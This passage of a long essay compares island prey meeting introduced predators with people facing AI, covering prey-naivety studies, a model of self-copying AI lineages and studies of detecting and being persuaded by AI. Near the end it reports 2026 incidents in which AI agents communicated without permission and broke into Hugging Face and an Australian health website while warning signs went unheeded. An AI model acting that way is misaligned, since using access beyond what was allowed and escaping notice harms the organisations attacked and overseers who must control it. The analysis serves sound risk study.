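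The stricter reading makes the remark defensible but less relevant, because people would be responsible for introducing AI too. The remark is wrong on the looser reading, but that doesn't show that cats succeeded because they were cleverer. They hunted at night and could reach nests on the ground. Together with the snake's success against Guam's crows, this supports Richards and colleagues' broader claim that intelligence doesn't decide such encounters. That claim weakens the second species argument, but not the argument from naivety.

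Boudry makes the related claim that predators rarely kill off all their prey and parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. He allows one exception, the large animals that early humans hunted to extinction, but the losses on islands show that introduced predators are another. His generalisation also suffers from survivorship bias, because we can no longer observe pairs in which the predator quickly destroyed the prey. It is least reliable for first encounters, which are the ones that matter for the comparison with AI.

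### Mutualism between unequal species

Species with very different abilities can benefit each other. Most of Guam's native trees relied on birds to spread their seeds, and the birds ate the fruit, a relationship biologists call mutualism. Richards and colleagues think mutualism is a far more likely outcome for people and AI than competition. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) suggests that the two could even become so interdependent that natural selection acts on them as a single unit.

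In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler supposed that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people as people depend on "the lower animals". Lo and Zhao, who work on finance and evolution at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a mathematical model to find out under what conditions he would be right.

The model contains lineages of AI systems that share the same software and infrastructure. Each copy in a lineage either uses some of its resources to help people or uses all of them to copy itself. If helping makes people richer or more numerous, every lineage benefits, including those that never help and so have more resources left for copying. Mutual benefit is therefore not enough to make helping spread.

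The risk of a shared failure can make helping spread. One fault may disable every copy in a lineage at once, and people may prefer to restore the copies that helped them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in an ordinary year each selfish copy becomes three and each helpful copy stays as one. In a year with a failure, people restore the helpful copies and the selfish ones disappear. If the two kinds of year alternate, a wholly selfish lineage dies out at the first failure, while a wholly helpful one survives but never grows.

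Now suppose that three-quarters of the copies help each year:

- ordinary year: 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5
- failure year: 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75
- both years together: 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125

The mixed lineage grows by 12.5% every two years and outcompetes the other two. Helping works like insurance, even if no copy cares about people or understands the arrangement.

The insurance works only if people can tell which systems helped them and AI needs people to recover. Lo and Zhao find that if people's accuracy in rewarding the right systems falls below a threshold, selection favours no helping at all, even when AI depends on people completely. AI also gains nothing by helping once it can repair itself well enough, however accurate people are.

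Both conditions can fail over time. AI lineages may put resources into repairing themselves, or grow so numerous that human help is spread too thinly to matter. Checking which systems deserve help takes effort but benefits everyone, so people are tempted to leave it to others. Selection may also favour some helpful behaviour, but not enough for people to survive. The result is more reassuring when AI can't repair itself at all. A decline in the human population then causes AI to decline too, and in the model people never disappear entirely. But the Aleutian foxes' dependence on birds didn't protect the birds, so this result may not hold outside the model's assumptions.

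The model does not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is, but it does show that dependence alone is a weak reason to expect mutualism. A species can also survive without being treated well. Boudry and Friederich note that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total weight of mammals. Cattle are numerous because people depend on them, but that dependence hasn't given cattle any control over their lives. Butler himself thought that people might become to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

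Unequal species can also coexist by keeping apart. Guam's swiftlets and starlings survive by nesting where snakes seldom reach them. A refuge isn't always necessary, though, as the saddleback's long coexistence with Pacific rats shows. People might find it harder to keep away from AI, because they are putting it into their workplaces, phones and homes. To avoid it, they would have to deliberately leave it out of some of these.

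### Birds did not make the snake

Guam's birds could not control whether the snake arrived, but people design AI, can test it before release and can decide not to build it. Carlsmith mentions this as one of his reservations about the comparison. *Instrumental succession* adds that AI was engineered, while evolution shaped human motives around reproduction. It warns that people who forget this difference will wrongly expect AI to behave like an organism.

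The warning is reasonable, but it can also support the argument from naivety. If AI doesn't behave like any organism, the defences that people developed against animals and one another may work poorly against it. Someone watching for ambition or malice could miss a system that caused harm without either.

People could refuse to introduce predators to islands, but this did not protect the wildlife when they chose badly. The settlers who released stoats in New Zealand expected a benefit, and most of the harm fell on birds. The brown tree snake reached Guam without anyone choosing to bring it. Human control protects against a danger only if people foresee it, have a reason to avoid it and can enforce their decision.

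The objection therefore depends on strong assumptions about developers and governments. For it to hold, their tests must reveal the dangerous behaviour before release. Decision-makers must consider harm to everyone, including those who gain nothing from the system. Companies and countries must be willing to hold back when a rival may not. And it must still be possible to refuse a system after people have come to rely on AI.

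Rana and Singh suggest that regulators' testing could include checking whether a system can copy itself, whether changes persist in the copies, what produces variation, what determines which versions spread, and what access the system has to computers and institutions. Developers would also keep records of each system's ancestry, and no system could acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised, absolute and complete.

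Refusing can also do harm. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that excessive caution about nuclear power led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution, and that suspending a COVID-19 vaccine over rare blood clots did more harm than good. He accepts that a catastrophic and irreversible risk may justify special caution. Like Müller and colleagues, he supports a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves. They disagree mainly about how soon such agents could exist and how much damage they could do before people stopped them.

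## How long naivety lasts and how much of the loss it explains

The argument from naivety assumes that prey are in special danger from a predator they did not evolve with. Biologists mostly accept this for first encounters, but they disagree about how long the danger lasts. If prey stay naive for centuries, naivety could explain why introduced predators go on doing damage long after they arrive. But if the survivors become wary within a few years, it can explain only the early losses.

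### Two analyses with different answers

The main evidence for lasting naivety is a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many experiments. In *Global determinants of prey naiveté to exotic predators*, Anton, Geraldi and colleagues (2020) found that prey in the sea and in fresh water were on average naive towards introduced predators, while prey on land were not. Naivety was strongest when the predator had no native relative in the same genus, as one would expect from Cox and Lima's archetypes. It also declined with the number of prey generations since the predator arrived, and prey might need about 200 generations on average to develop defences.

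Two hundred generations is about two centuries for a small mammal that breeds at a year old, and a thousand years for a bird with a five-year generation. The figure is uncertain, because Anton and colleagues had only 40 studies, from 47 sites, to cover the whole world. An average over many populations can also decline gradually when each population changed within a few years but at a different time.

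*Multi-trophic native and non-native prey naïveté shape marine invasion success* reports that a native clam did not recognise the Asian shore crab, a recent arrival. The crab, in turn, recognised a native predator but defended itself badly. When researchers tethered crabs in the field for 24 hours, predators ate every Asian shore crab, but only one native blue crab and one green crab, a species introduced much earlier.

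In *Savviness of prey to introduced predators*, Wallach, Ramp and colleagues (2022) argue that naivety does not last. They limited their meta-analysis to mammals under 5 kilograms and the medium-sized mammals that hunt them, such as foxes and cats. The prey had to live free in the same place as the predator, and to have been born there or arrived by themselves, which excluded captive animals and animals that people had moved. Two of the team, Wallach and Lundgren, also questioned whether cats and foxes caused Australia's mammal extinctions.

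That left 26 studies, with 134 experiments on 36 prey species. In each experiment, researchers put out the scent of a predator and a control scent and compared the animals' behaviour. Some measured how much food the animals left uneaten, others how often they looked around or how active they were. To put such different measurements on one scale, Wallach and colleagues used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the ordinary spread of the results:

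g = (mean response to predator scent − mean response to control scent) ÷ pooled standard deviation

Suppose mice leave 12 seeds in a tray that smells of fox and 9 in a clean tray, and the standard deviation is 5 seeds. Then g is (12 − 9) ÷ 5, or 0.6. Researchers usually call a value near 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A negative value would mean the mice were bolder near the fox scent.

The average g was 0.6 for both native and introduced predators, each with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 0.9. Wallach and colleagues found no sign that prey were less wary of introduced predators that differed more from the native ones in ancestry or in traits such as size, diet and hunting method. They also found no sign that wariness increased with time since the predator arrived.

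The finding about time is less precise than it sounds. Wallach and colleagues estimate that g changes by 0.003 per generation, with a confidence interval of −0.008 to 0.014. These figures appear to be simple changes per generation. If so, the central estimate would add 0.6 to g over 200 generations, and the upper limit would add 1.4 over 100. The data are therefore compatible with no change, but also with the slow improvement that Anton and colleagues describe.

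Wallach and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the choice of studies. Anton and colleagues combined prey that had lived with a predator and prey that had not, and mixed dangerous predators with less dangerous ones. Wallach and colleagues' narrower sample is better for judging whether experienced land mammals stay naive, but it has no bearing on clams or fish.

### Other tests on land

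Later work on foxes supports Wallach's side. *Prey responses to foxes are not determined by nativeness* (Wooster, 2024) compared desert mammals in Australia, where people introduced the red fox, with those in North America and Israel, where foxes are native. Wooster had also worked on the 2022 paper. The experiments measured how much food was left when the animals stopped foraging, since an animal that senses danger leaves sooner. Small mammals in all three regions became more vigilant when they smelled fox, and the increase was similar in each region.

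Some Australian lizards also recognise predators by smell. Webster, Massaro and colleagues (2018), in *Native reptiles alter their foraging in the presence of the olfactory cues*, put wild-caught skinks and geckos one at a time into a Y-shaped maze with insects at the end of each arm. They sprayed one arm with a scent made from the droppings of a cat, a fox or one of three native predators. Skinks ate 0.62 insects on average in the unscented arms and 0.13 in the arms that smelled of a predator. For geckos the figures were 1.36 and 0.59. Kangaroo scent had no significant effect, so the lizards were not just avoiding the smell of a strange animal.

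Cats had lived in that area since the mid-1800s and foxes since the early 1900s. The lizards may have learned or evolved the response in that time, or they may have a general reaction to predators that includes new ones. Not every reptile there reacts to the new predators. Webster and colleagues cite a river turtle that changed its nesting behaviour when it smelled a native quoll, a cat-sized marsupial predator, but not when it smelled a fox.

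Prey can also recognise a predator and still respond badly. *Australian native mammals recognize and respond to alien predators* (Banks, Carthey and Bytheway, 2018) reviewed 94 responses and found that the mammals consistently recognised both foxes and cats. Wallach and colleagues cite it as showing equal wariness towards native and introduced predators. But in four of the seven studies on cats, the animals took more risks, which would be level 2 naivety. Seven studies is a small sample, but cats have done some of the worst damage. Banks and colleagues conclude that a simple failure to recognise cats and foxes does not explain why the damage continues, and they call for research into whether the prey respond appropriately.

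Bandicoots provide the best evidence that naivety can persist on land. In Sydney they avoided yards with dogs but not yards with cats. Carthey and Banks attribute this to the bandicoots' long experience of dingoes, but Wallach and colleagues object that the reason may instead be that dogs are more dangerous to bandicoots than cats are. Dingoes never reached Tasmania, so the bandicoots there provide a test. According to *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?*, they still appear naive towards both dogs and cats after about 200 years with them. If danger alone explained the Sydney result, Tasmanian bandicoots should avoid dogs too. Bandicoots live only a few years, so 200 years is probably at least 100 generations, which fits Anton's slow estimate better than Wallach's quick one.

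### Only survivors can take the tests

Imagine that cats reach ten islands, each with its own species of ground-nesting bird. On six islands the birds ignore the cats and die out within 20 years. On the other four the birds are wary enough to survive. A century later a researcher tests every living population and finds all four wary of cats. The measurements are correct, but concluding from them that island birds cope well with cats would be wrong for the six species that died out.

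This survivorship filter can also hide the effect of time. If naive populations vanish within a few years, the ones that remain were wary from the beginning and need not become warier. Wallach's flat trend is equally consistent with this filtering and with rapid learning.

The filter also affects studies that do find naivety. A population can stay naive beside an introduced predator for centuries only if the predator kills too few of its members to matter much, as may be true of the New Caledonian gecko that ignores the smell of cats. Carthey and Banks point out that naivety cannot last forever, because prey that survive must eventually adapt. The more deadly the predator, the sooner the prey should adapt or die out. Anton's 200 generations may therefore describe mostly prey under light predation, and are a poor guide to how long birds on a small island full of cats had before they adapted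 or died out.

The filter may also partly explain another of Wallach's results. Among the small mammals studied, larger species were warier than smaller ones, whether the predator was native or introduced. Wallach and colleagues suggest that animals match their wariness to the risk, since Australian foxes and cats seem most likely to take mammals of roughly half a kilogram to a kilogram. But predators would also have wiped out unwary populations fastest among the prey they hunted most. Science News Explores' *Cats and foxes are eating up Australia's mammals* reports that the Australian mammals most at risk weighed between 35 grams and 5.5 kilograms, a convenient size for a cat or fox to hunt.

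Wallach and colleagues concede much of this. Most of the species in their sample are not threatened, and only one study of a threatened species met their criteria. In that study, bilbies, which are long-eared burrowing marsupials, responded to the scent of cats. Wallach and colleagues accept that short-term naivety towards unfamiliar predators is well supported, that islands provide the clearest examples, and that naivety may have contributed to past extinctions. They also say that their results cannot predict whether a predator introduced in the future would wipe out its prey. Their claim is about animals whose ancestors survived first contact, so it doesn't settle what happened to moa or to Guam's white-eyes.

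They call the role of naivety in past extinctions untestable. That is true of the extinct animals, but conservationists and returning wildlife have since created many new first encounters, and biologists observed some of them.

### How quickly wariness comes and goes

Moose in parts of North America that had lived without wolves and brown bears for decades reacted less to these predators' sounds and scents. They were easier to kill when the predators first came back, but they learned quickly. Smith and colleagues cite research in which prey regained the ability to recognise a returning predator within a single generation.

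Moose had an evolutionary history with wolves, so they may have needed only a reminder. The burrowing bettong, a small relative of the kangaroo, is a closer parallel to island prey because it has no such history with cats. Wallach and colleagues describe a semi-captive group in central Australia that researchers exposed to cats. The bettongs behaved more warily within 18 months and were larger and faster within four years. Brushtail possums without experience of predators avoided cat urine 12 months after their release.

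Some of this was probably learning, and some may have been selection, since cats that catch the boldest animals leave a warier group behind even if no individual has changed. Unlike selection, learning can spread through a population without many deaths.

Some aquatic animals can learn to recognize a new predator with little experience. Martin (2014), in *Naïve prey exhibit reduced antipredator behavior and survivorship*, describes minnows that learned to treat the smell of an unfamiliar pike as dangerous when it was mixed with the smell of minnows the pike had eaten. Some crayfish responded to the smell of a predatory fish after being exposed for two hours to both that smell and the chemicals that injured crayfish release. Both animals needed only a general sign of danger, the scent of their own injured kind, that they could connect with the new predator, so neither had to survive an attack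 to learn.

Animals can also lose wariness quickly. Northern quolls that had lived for 13 years on an Australian island without dingoes or cats reacted less to the scent of either than mainland quolls did. Possums that had been free of introduced predators for 15 years spent more time on the ground. Tammar wallabies taken to New Zealand and isolated from predators there for 130 years no longer adjusted their vigilance to group size. Populations in close contact with people, where some predators are scarcer, reduced their defences within 20 generations on average.

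All these periods show when researchers tested the animals, so the quolls may have lost their wariness well before the thirteenth year, and the bettongs may have become cautious before the eighteenth month. The quolls' loss of wariness is still a warning for conservation, because people often use islands to protect threatened species, and those animals may become harder to return to the mainland with each year they stay.

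### Stone wētā and weka

*Predator Experience Shapes Behaviour* (Johnson, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared stone wētā, large flightless insects from New Zealand, on two islands about two kilometres apart in Lake Wānaka. In 2004 conservationists released weka, large flightless birds that eat insects, on one of the islands, Mou Waho, where about 200 now live. The other island, Mou Tapu, has no weka.

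Late in 2022 the team collected 31 wētā from Mou Waho and 39 from Mou Tapu and tested them in a laboratory. To imitate an attack, they prodded each insect on the abdomen with a glass rod, up to ten times, until it defended itself. At the first prod, 84% of the wētā from the island with weka defended themselves, compared with 58% of the others. Both groups used the same defences, such as fending off the rod, fleeing, or rasping their hind legs against the body. Living with weka had apparently made the wētā defend themselves at a lower level of danger.

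Wētā from the two islands otherwise behaved much alike, with no measurable difference in how long they took to enter a shelter or how much they moved. In the field, the team found wētā in several places on Mou Tapu, including among rocks by the shore, but on Mou Waho only under very large rocks near the top of the island. Weka had probably eaten the wētā in places that were easier to reach, so the insects tested in the laboratory were survivors. Learning, selection and this filtering of the sample could all have produced the difference in behaviour between the islands.

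The experiment had only one island of each kind, so something other than weka might also explain the result. Weka, unlike cats, are also not new to wētā. Both islands lie within the birds' old range, and weka can swim, so they had probably lived on both at some time. The result therefore suggests that an old defence can become stronger again within 18 years, but it doesn't show that an animal can acquire a defence against a kind of predator its ancestors never met.

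### Training prey before release

Conservationists in Australia keep many threatened mammals behind fences that exclude cats and foxes. The ecologist Christopher Jolly told Mongabay (*Release the cats*, 2022) that these reserves, though large, are tiny compared with the areas the animals once occupied. Attempts to return the animals to unfenced land have mostly failed. *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté* (Moseby, Blumstein and Letnic, 2015) cites a review that attributed about 80% of the failed mammal introductions in Australia to foxes and cats.

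One response is to teach captive animals about predators. Trainers pair a predator's image or scent with something unpleasant. They have fired rubber bands and water pistols at animals, played loud noises and wheeled stuffed predators towards them. The animals often become more cautious, and untrained animals sometimes learn this caution from trained ones.

Predator training is meant to help animals live longer after release, but few researchers have measured whether it does. Moseby and colleagues found that the studies reporting better survival all involved native predators. In one of these studies, trainers exposed houbara bustards, large ground birds of dry country, to a live predator. Moseby and colleagues doubt that training with rubber bands and stuffed animals produces the fear an animal learns by escaping a real attack.

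Researchers have proposed training prey by exposing them to limited numbers of real predators. Prey that survive an encounter can learn from it, and those with better defences leave more young. Real predators also select for traits that help prey survive them, while a human trainer might select for the wrong traits. *Reversing the effects of evolutionary prey naiveté through controlled predator exposure* describes an experiment in which researchers kept naive greater bilbies with a controlled number of feral cats for two years in a large fenced paddock, to test whether prior exposure could make later releases more successful.

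The prey have time to improve because people limit the number of cats by counting them and fencing them in. Nobody did that for the birds of Guam or Stephens Island. The bettongs therefore show that a mammal can quickly become warier of cats when people limit the danger, but not that it would have survived an ordinary invasion.

### Evolutionary rescue

Without people to limit the predators, a population can survive only if its defences improve faster than it disappears. Gomulkiewicz and Holt worked out much of the theory of this kind of rescue in *When Does Evolution by Natural Selection Prevent Extinction?* (1995). The population shrinks because most of its members are badly suited to the new conditions. But the badly suited members die sooner or leave fewer young, so the average member becomes better suited. Rescue depends on whether the population starts growing again before it is so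 small that chance events could wipe it out.

A simple example with invented numbers shows how this works. Cats reach an island with 10,000 birds, of which 5% are wary. Young birds take after their parents, and none of them learn. The number of naive birds falls by 30% a year, while the number of wary birds grows by 5%. After t years the total is

9,500 × 0.7^t + 500 × 1.05^t

| Year | Naive birds | Wary birds | Total |
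|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 6 | 1,118 | 670 | 1,788 |
| 12 | 131 | 898 | 1,029 |
| 30 | 0 | 2,161 | 2,161 |

The population loses about 90% of its birds before it starts growing again in year 12, and it takes about 61 years to return to 10,000. Wary birds become the majority in year 8, while the total is still falling. Someone who only counted birds at that point would think the species was going extinct, even though its recovery had already begun.

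If the population starts at 200 birds, again with 5% of them wary, every number in the table shrinks by a factor of fifty, so the low point is about 21 birds. In the calculation they recover just as the larger population did, but one storm, one poor breeding season or a run of male chicks could wipe out a real population of 21. This is one reason small islands are so dangerous for their animals, even for populations with some useful variation.

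The share of wary birds at the start matters as much as the size of the population. After thousands of years of relaxed selection, 5% may be too high an estimate. If only ten of the 10,000 birds are wary, the population falls until year 22, when about 33 birds are left. A large population that has almost completely lost its defences is then in nearly as much danger as the population of 200. If none are wary, fewer than one bird would remain after 26 years, unless a helpful mutation appeared first.

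Rescue also fails if even the best-defended birds cannot replace themselves. If wary birds decline by 5% a year instead of growing, they still outlast the naive ones, and after 50 years about 38 birds remain, all wary. A researcher who tested them would find no naivety, yet the population would still be dying out. Guam may have been like this when its snakes were most numerous.

Learning would improve the odds in the first examples, because naive birds could become wary without waiting for a new generation, but it wouldn't help in the last one. Real populations don't decline at a steady rate, because predators may become scarcer as their prey does, or may live on other food and keep hunting.

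### Naivety's share of the damage

Introduced predators have about twice the effect of native ones on native prey, according to *Novel predators emit novel cues*, and biologists commonly attribute the difference to naivety. Experiments on surviving mammals make this explanation doubtful for predators that arrived long ago. If a bush rat is as wary of foxes as of native predators, naivety can't explain why foxes do more harm.

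Introduced predators may cause heavy losses partly because there are so many of them. Two cats can kill about twice as many animals as one, however wary the animals are. According to Moseby and colleagues, introduced predators become so common because they may have escaped the larger predators, competitors and parasites that limited them at home, and because they often have plenty of introduced or native prey. Wallach and colleagues similarly suggest that the damage may depend more on local ecological conditions than on whether a predator is native.

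But the number of predators cannot be the whole explanation. Moseby and colleagues describe releases of threatened mammals that failed because of one cat or a few. At one site in inland Australia, individual cats ruined a large reintroduction even though managers had intensively controlled feral animals. For so few predators to do so much harm, the prey must fare very badly in each encounter. Naivety is a likely reason, but released animals are also easier to catch because they are in unfamiliar country and may have grown up in captivity. Native predators have also caused bird releases to fail in the Caribbean and Saudi Arabia.

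Very few experiments directly test whether wariness improves survival. Martin compared crayfish from Louisiana farms, which had never met predatory fish, with crayfish caught in the wild. Wild crayfish hid about 80% of the time when they smelled largemouth bass, while farmed ones did not react. He then tethered 25 of each along the shores of five lakes. After 24 hours, about 45% of the wild crayfish were alive, compared with 15% of the farmed ones. The farmed crayfish survived a third as often, but more than half of the wild ones also died. The tethers limited both groups' ability to escape, and farming may have changed the crayfish in other ways besides keeping them from predatory fish. Bass are also a native predator that the crayfish evolved with, so the experiment measures the effect of growing up without predatory fish, not of evolving without them.

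Naivety should matter most at the start, because mistakes at a first meeting are far more serious for the prey than for the predator. In *Deadly intentions*, Bytheway, Price and Banks (2016) placed bandicoot scent where introduced foxes had no experience of bandicoots. The foxes showed more interest in it than in the scent of black rats, prey they had evolved with. A fox loses very little if it investigates a strange smell and finds nothing to eat, but a bandicoot that investigates a strange fox may be killed. A bandicoot also loses feeding time if it runs from every strange smell.

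Naivety probably made the first years much worse for the extinct island birds and left smaller populations that other dangers then wiped out. It is less clear how often naivety decided whether a species died out, because some prey change their behaviour and decline anyway. *Restoring vertebrate predator populations can provide landscape‐scale biological control of established invasive vertebrates* cites island foxes off California, which changed their active hours after golden eagles arrived but kept declining in number.

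## Whether people can recognise and contain a threat they did not evolve with

Researchers can no longer test how wary Guam's birds were, but they can still test people's defences against AI. Based on the three levels of naivety, they could test whether people notice a dangerous system, respond to it suitably, and respond strongly enough to stop it.

### Telling AI's work from people's

Mencía and colleagues tested lizards by putting them in tanks that smelled of snakes. The nearest equivalent for people is to show them a text, a voice or a picture and ask whether a machine made it.

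Most people do little better than guessing when they try to tell machine-written text from human-written text. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news items from 1,054 people. Their ratings of machine-written and human-written items overlapped almost completely, and the averages differed by 0.04 standard deviations. Small models that anyone can download fooled them as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o did.

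Professional expertise doesn't help much. The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes a study in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. In another study, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists couldn't distinguish AI answers from expert answers to newspaper readers' mental-health questions. Experience with AI seems more useful. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), people who use language models every day for writing can identify AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and point to the phrases that gave it away.

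People also have difficulty recognising AI-generated voices. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that listeners took a cloned voice for the real speaker about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they correctly identified the AI voices about 60% of the time.

The results for images vary much more. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, reports an average accuracy of 54% for 165 people, but he had chosen difficult pictures. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people correctly judged 76% of AI images and 74% of real photographs, and accuracy for single AI images ranged from 32% to 99%. Average accuracy therefore depends on the choice of pictures as well as people's ability.

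People did best with portraits. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) describes a web experiment in which people judged one face at a time as real or AI. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) gives figures apparently from the same experiment. People correctly identified 84.7% of the AI portraits and 85.7% of the real ones, but accuracy fell to about 72% among people in their fifties and 66% among those in their sixties. The newest AI models do better than young adults, so people, unlike birds, could use machines to make up for their own weakness.

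These studies matter for fraud and fake news, but they are only a partial test of level 1 naivety. A lizard that reacts to a snake's scent has recognised a predator, whereas someone who spots an AI-written article has recognised only that a machine wrote it, and most such articles are harmless. Similarly, people who use a chatbot at work already know that it is AI, but they can't tell from that whether it is dangerous.

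### Noticing a dangerous system

Two incidents in 2026 are closer to a real test, because AI agents did something harmful and people had to notice.

The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. The company disclosed it on 16 July and attributed it to "an autonomous AI agent", but didn't know whose, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that a security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to connect their agents to the break-in on 20 July. The company disclosed the connection publicly the next day.

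Hugging Face thus recognised what kind of attacker it faced within five days, while OpenAI took nine to discover that the attackers were its own. OpenAI could have known sooner, because in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, a team there had seen agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this behaviour was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's technical report as showing that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

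This resembles level 1 naivety in birds, except that an organisation can fail to recognise a danger that some of its members have seen. This can happen if they don't understand what they saw or don't tell the people who make decisions.

The delay in Australia was longer. An OpenAI agent broke into a government website for Medicare statistics on 18 June (19 June in Australia). Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of past activity. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. Nobody there noticed the email until the next day, and the news reached the Prime Minister's office nine days after the email arrived.

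The Australian government had not itself detected the intrusion. AP's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* reports that an official inquiry would examine why. The government said the agent had not reached any personal information.

Both delays are very short compared with Guam, where more than 30 years passed between the snake's arrival and Savidge's announcement. But the snake needed decades to build up its numbers, and an AI system might not. The 83-day delay in Australia did little harm because the agent itself did little harm, so the case is less informative about an agent doing serious damage. Serious damage might be easier to notice but would also leave less time to respond.

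These delays also come from only two cases, a small sample, and both were incidents that somebody eventually found. Undetected incidents would have longer delays, but they are missing from the record. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

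Later incidents could show whether people are naive at this level. If staff who had the evidence kept mistaking such activity for ordinary faults, and usually learned the truth from the damage, that would be strong evidence of naivety. A continuing fall in the time between the first sign and its recognition would be evidence against it. Outsiders can measure that time only if companies publish the date of the earliest sign as well as the date of discovery. OpenAI published both for the Hugging Face incident, and AP reports that it has announced a framework for disclosing such incidents.

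### Whether AI is a familiar kind of deceiver

People have long dealt with deception by other people, which might have prepared them for AI better than anything prepared Guam's white-eyes for a snake. Sperber, Clément and colleagues, in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), argue that people have mental mechanisms that guard against being misled. They reason that humans depend heavily on what others tell them, which exposes them to mistakes and lies, so listening could remain worthwhile only if listeners could limit the damage.

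With these mechanisms, a listener judges whether the speaker is competent and honest, and whether the claim fits what the listener already knows. Hugo Mercier, one of the team, later argued that these mechanisms make people hard to deceive. If he is right and the mechanisms work on AI, then an AI that misleads people by talking to them belongs to a familiar archetype, the human liar.

*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) accepts Mercier's view of human conversation but denies that it applies to AI. A fluent, confident person risks a reputation, has interests that listeners can take into account, and eventually suffers for being wrong, so listeners can learn something from that person's confidence. Developers train AI towards what readers prefer, which produces the same confident manner without the same risk. In the paper's words, "the machinery is intact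 and its cue ecology is broken". On this view people would be naive at level 2, like the mudsnails that hide from crayfish under the rocks where crayfish live. People do check the speaker, but they rely on signs that no longer mean what they used to.

*Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) suggests a more basic failure, in which AI messages may not trigger the check on the source at all because AI has no precedent in human evolution. The messages may also pass the check on content by imitating scientific writing. The paper derives these possibilities from the theory and does not claim to have observed them.

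Checking the content of a claim probably works better with AI than checking its source. Someone who knows that the bridge in their town is open can reject a false report that it has closed, whether the report comes from a chatbot or a neighbour. Checking the content should therefore work as well on AI as on people, at least for subjects the listener knows. As for the source, AI companies have reputations, and a user who catches a chatbot in an error may trust it less afterwards. But the company may replace the model a few months later, and what the user learned about the old one may not apply to the new one.

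### Persuasion by AI and by experts

The best evidence on how people respond to AI in conversation comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

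The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The top prize was £1,000, and the debaters could choose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. All 56 had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. AI still did better than every group:

| Persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
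|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's mind, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

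The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead and performed no better or worse than the debaters. It also made only about 12 factual claims per conversation, instead of 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds.

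Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. People's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false, with a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is evidence against the idea that checking content will protect people, although the setting was demanding, since few people can check dozens of claims about public policy in a quarter of an hour. AI's lead was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0, as one would expect if prior knowledge helps people to check.

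This fits level 3 naivety at least as well as level 2, in which people would be responding to AI as if it were a well-informed person. Once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the number of claims, whether the persuader was a person or an AI made no clear difference. People have the same weakness when they talk to one another, and AI can exploit it much faster. The situation is closer to island prey facing a familiar predator in far greater strength than to prey meeting a snake for the first time.

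The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked with an AI or with professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. One conversation with an AI therefore does little, if any, lasting harm to a person's judgment. But many people talk to chatbots every day, and nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations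 accumulate.

The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers about matters in which they had little at stake. The researchers had told the AI to persuade them, so the experiments don't show that an AI would try to persuade people for its own purposes. And a change of mind isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone who hears more accurate facts may end up better informed.

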